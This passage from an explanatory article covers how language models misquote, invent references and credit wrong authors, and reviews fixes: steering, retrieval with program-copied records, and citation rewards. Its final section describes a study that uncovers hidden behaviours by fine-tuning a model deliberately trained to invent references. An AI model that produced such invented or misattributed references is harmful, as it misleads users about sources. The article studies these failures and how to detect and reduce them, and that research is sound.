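*Truth Forest* (2023) describes a related method and lists its answers to the 16 misquotation questions, counting 8 as corrected. Before steering, a Llama 2 model credited Mark Twain with "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar". After steering, it said the line was "often attributed to Mark Twain", but that there was no evidence he ever said or wrote it. People usually attribute the line to Sigmund Freud, also without good evidence. The steered model added the standard wording of a correction to its own wrong guess, instead of naming Freud as the person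 usually misquoted.

In another answer, steering replaced a false attribution with a false denial. When asked what Gandhi said about changing the world, the unsteered model gave the popular misquotation "Be the change you wish to see in the world". The steered model replied that Gandhi left no recorded statements on the subject, which *Truth Forest* counts as a correction. But in 1913 Gandhi wrote that if we could change ourselves, the tendencies in the world would also change.

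Later methods choose the heads more carefully. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% over the method of Li and colleagues, which they found could also make models add unsupported claims. A higher score wouldn't show that a model had learned who said what. Anyone who trains or steers a model to correct misquotations should also test it on genuine quotations, in case it denies those too.

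### Copying a record instead of retyping it

Developers can avoid much of the problem with references by not relying on the model's memory for them. Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does, even a database built from the same training text. Retrieval gives the model access to such a database, but the result depends on whether the model itself writes the final reference.

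Szeider tested this with the 104 vaguely described computer science papers. Some runs used web search, and in others a program copied the database record. In a third version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the same database but typed the reference itself.

| Result | Web search | Database, model retypes | Database, program copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
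| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Author list cut short | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Access to the database alone stopped the model from inventing details. When it retyped records, its remaining errors were mostly omissions, such as missing page numbers, volumes or identifiers. Having a program copy the records eliminated these omissions. The model still chose the wrong paper about as often, because the descriptions were often too vague to identify a single paper. In ordinary use, the model could ask which paper the user meant.

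Rao and Callison-Burch tested a compromise in which three models wrote references with web search, then corrected them against records that a program had fetched. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details. When the models had to search, fetch and write in one step, they improved less, and the rate of new errors was 4.8%. The models still wrote the final references, so the omissions that Szeider found could still occur.

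Both tests probably make copying look somewhat better than it is. Szeider took the correct answers from the same database that the program copied from. Rao and Callison-Burch built much of their answer key with the program that fetched the records, though they also checked other databases. If a record credits the wrong author, a perfect copy of it counts as correct.

### Training a model to choose its sources

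Copying can't ensure that a source supports the claim beside it. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a two-part citation reward for a model that searches and writes reports. The first part is the share of cited identifiers that match retrieved passages, which discourages phantom references. For the second, a judge model compares each claim with its cited passages and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim scores 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it needs one.

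This is much better than rewarding the number of citations, because a reference that only looks convincing gets no reward. But the judge is given only the retrieved passages, so it would miss an error in them.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small Qwen model to find the paper that a published passage cites. The model searches for papers, reads them and chooses one, and earns a reward only if the passage's author cited that paper. This teaches the model to look for real sources, but the reward also counts authors' mistaken citations as correct. If a passage cited a critique of the Hawthorne effect as support for it, the model would earn its reward by repeating the quotation error. Removing passages whose sources don't support them would help, though someone would first have to read the sources.

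### From invented references to wrong authors

The remedies so far treat phantom references and wrong authors as separate problems, but a November 2026 study suggests that they may be connected inside a model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They reasoned that a model that already has a tendency should learn related behaviour more readily than one without it.

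One model Kane and colleagues tested was a version of Qwen3-14B that other researchers had trained to invent references when asked for sources on AI safety. Kane's team fine-tuned this model and the original Qwen3-14B on 200 examples of a different error. In each example, the prompt contained a correct reference and a request for a sentence introducing the paper, and the answer also credited someone who hadn't written it. One answer credited a 2001 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky to Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky. Before this fine-tuning, both models rarely made this error.

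The team trained only a small set of added weights and let a randomly chosen fraction of them change. Neither the original model nor the one trained to invent references learned the error when very few weights could change, and both learned it when all of them could. The difference was clearest when 10–20% could change, with the model trained to invent references adding wrong authors much more often.

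This result is surprising because the two errors seem to need different abilities. A model that invents a reference may be filling a gap in its knowledge, but here the prompt named the right author. Training a model to invent references seems to have made it easier to teach it to add wrong authors. If the two errors are also connected in ordinary models, training them not to invent references might also make them add wrong authors less often, and a few careless examples in later training might bring both errors back.

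But the experiment doesn't establish a specific tendency towards false attribution. Kane and colleagues compared the citation-inventing model only with the original Qwen3-14B on this task. They had six other models with unrelated odd behaviours, such as defending the dignity of household objects, but didn't train those to add wrong authors. Any model that has already learned one odd behaviour might learn another more easily. This explanation is less likely given a separate experiment, in which four of five other models responded mainly to examples of their own behaviour, though none of those behaviours involved citations.

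The sample prompts for training and testing also use the same paper by Yudkowsky, with only the setting changed from a graduate seminar to a summer school. On such prompts, a model could score highly by learning to add Russell, without learning to add wrong authors in general. Kane and colleagues don't report how often their method gives false alarms or misses a real tendency. They also started with a model that researchers had trained to invent references, which may differ from one that came to invent them through ordinary training. A more direct test would be to train an ordinary model not to invent references, then count how often it still gives real papers the wrong authors.
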